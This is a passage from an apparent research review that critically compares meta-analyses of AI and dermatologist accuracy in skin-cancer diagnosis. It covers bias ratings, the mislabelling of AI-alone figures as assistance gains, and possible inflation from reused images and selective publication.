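All three analyses support the conclusion that AI and dermatologists perform about equally well, but which scores higher depends on the method. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues used unweighted averages, so a result based on 26 melanomas counted as much as one based on 653. Four of their ten AI results came from one study, the report on DERM by Thomas and colleagues, with one for each trust and software version. The published percentages imply that these four averaged about 98% sensitivity and the other six about 69%.

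In three of the studies, dermatologists and algorithms judged the same lesions, which allows five direct comparisons. In all five, the algorithm had lower sensitivity and higher specificity than the dermatologists. AI's slightly higher sensitivity in the plain averages therefore comes from comparing different studies with different patients.

Diao and colleagues attribute the variation among AI systems almost entirely to differences in their cutoffs, because their model estimated a perfect correlation between sensitivity and the false alarm rate. But with only six results, such a model can return a perfect correlation because it has too little data to estimate the true one. If only the cutoffs differed, every system would have the same diagnostic odds ratio. The ratios calculated from the published percentages range from about 11 to 36, so the systems also differed in ability, though far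 less than one would infer from their sensitivities, which ranged from 16% to 97%.

### What the bias ratings mean

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues rated the studies with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It covers patient selection, the test being evaluated, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear, and separately consider whether the study resembles ordinary practice.

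| Area | Main problem | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Nine studies admitted only suspicious, pigmented or melanocytic lesions | High risk |
| Index test | Nine studies scored only "melanoma" or "not melanoma" | High risk |
| Reference standard | Nine studies did not report whether pathologists knew the dermatologist's diagnosis | Unclear risk |

A high rating means that the design could have distorted the result, not that it did. The most serious problem is patient selection. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues say this probably makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, since ordinary practice includes many obviously benign lesions.

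The rating for two-way scoring is more debatable. Such scoring hides confusion between other diagnoses, and doctors in practice have more than two to choose from, but it doesn't by itself make the count of recognised melanomas wrong. An Austrian study distorted its results more clearly by counting patients instead of lesions, so a dermatologist who found one of a patient's two melanomas would have been counted as fully successful.

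The unclear rating matters for comparisons with AI because a pathologist who has read the dermatologist's opinion may lean towards it in a borderline case. This would make the dermatologist look more accurate than an algorithm whose answer the pathologist never saw.

### Comparisons with AI mistaken for gains from AI

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 studies and pooled 19 to compare algorithms working alone with clinicians working alone, a different question from the one Krakowski and colleagues addressed. Eleven of the 53 also tested clinicians with AI advice, and nine of those reported an improvement, but the review did not pool these results.

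| Comparison | Clinicians' sensitivity, specificity | AI's sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 79.8%, 73.6% | 87.0%, 77.1% |
| Generalists | 64.6%, 72.8% | 92.5%, 66.5% |
| Expert dermatologists | 84.2%, 74.4% | 86.3%, 78.4% |

*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026), an umbrella review of 37 earlier reviews, mistakenly presents these figures as gains from AI assistance. It reports that AI augmentation raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% and experts' from 84.2% to 86.3%, but the higher figure in each pair is the algorithm's own score, as the review's summary table shows. *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification*, a 2025 umbrella review, correctly reports the overall figures as a comparison of AI with clinicians.

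The error affects the conclusions. Sollis and colleagues report in their abstract that assistance benefits generalists by 28% and specialists by 2%, and they warn that it increases generalists' false alarms. In the studies that Krakowski and colleagues pooled, non-dermatologists' sensitivity rose by 13 points, less than half as much, and their specificity also rose. The figures from Salinas and colleagues are for an algorithm that replaces generalists. Among 1,000 lesions, 50 of them cancers, it would find about 14 more cancers than generalists and raise 60 more false alarms. A generalist who only consults the algorithm will sometimes overrule it, so the result would probably fall between those of the generalist alone and the algorithm alone.

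Sollis and colleagues are right that non-specialists seem to gain most from AI assistance, since their review also cites Krakowski's results. But they say that all the studies of assistance were experiments with selected images, overlooking the four clinic studies that Krakowski and colleagues included.

Other recent meta-analyses also pool algorithms alone. *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82%, and describes these as in line with Krakowski's figures for assisted clinicians. The similarity is not evidence that assistance works, because the 2026 figures are for AI alone. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* gives 88% and 85%, also without clinicians. The best pooled estimate for assisted clinicians therefore still comes from studies published by 2022, before clinicians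 tested newer models such as PanDerm.

It also leaves open whether clinicians with AI do better than the AI alone, because Krakowski and colleagues compared them only with unaided clinicians. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, across all kinds of task. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. These experiments did not use image classifiers like those in the skin studies, but an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern.

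### Why pooled gains may be too large

Many studies use the same images. Sollis and colleagues found the HAM10000 image set in 18 of their 37 reviews and could not check how far the studies in those reviews overlapped. Both the 2020 experiment by Tschandl and colleagues and the PanDerm study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* tested readers on images from the 2018 ISIC challenge. A meta-analysis that pooled the two would treat them as independent, although any quirk of those images would affect both. Reusing images would make the gain from AI look more consistent than it is, and would inflate it if the images happened to suit classifiers.

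According to Salinas and colleagues, 1,195 of the 1,511 test images (79%) came from Vienna and the Queensland practice, the two sites that supplied HAM10000. The classifier that advised readers in 2020 had been trained on images from the same places, so its advice was probably better than it would be in an unfamiliar clinic. The effect on Krakowski's analysis is limited because only three of the 12 studies used public image collections.

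The choice of lesions could also inflate the gain. Researchers often leave out blurred images and diagnoses that the classifier never learned, which makes the AI's advice more accurate. Half of the 12 studies gave readers no clinical information, which probably lowered their unaided accuracy and left them more room to improve. In the nine studies where the same readers diagnosed each case twice, the gain also includes any benefit of a second look. In one Korean trial, the second look may have accounted for about half of the gain.

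Selective publication would add to these effects. Suppose AI advice adds 3 points of accuracy and each study's estimate has a standard error of 4 points. If journals publish every study with a statistically significant gain but only one in five of the others, the average gain in the published studies will be about 5 points.

Meta-analysts look for signs of unpublished studies with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its size. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the plot is lopsided. Krakowski and colleagues found no significant asymmetry, but ten studies are too few for a sensitive test. They also tested the unaided and assisted results separately. Testing the gains from AI would have been more informative, because a study is more likely to go unpublished because AI made little difference than because its readers had low accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues,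 with far more data, did find an asymmetry in the gains over unaided people. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so they could not check whether unpublished experiments had smaller gains.
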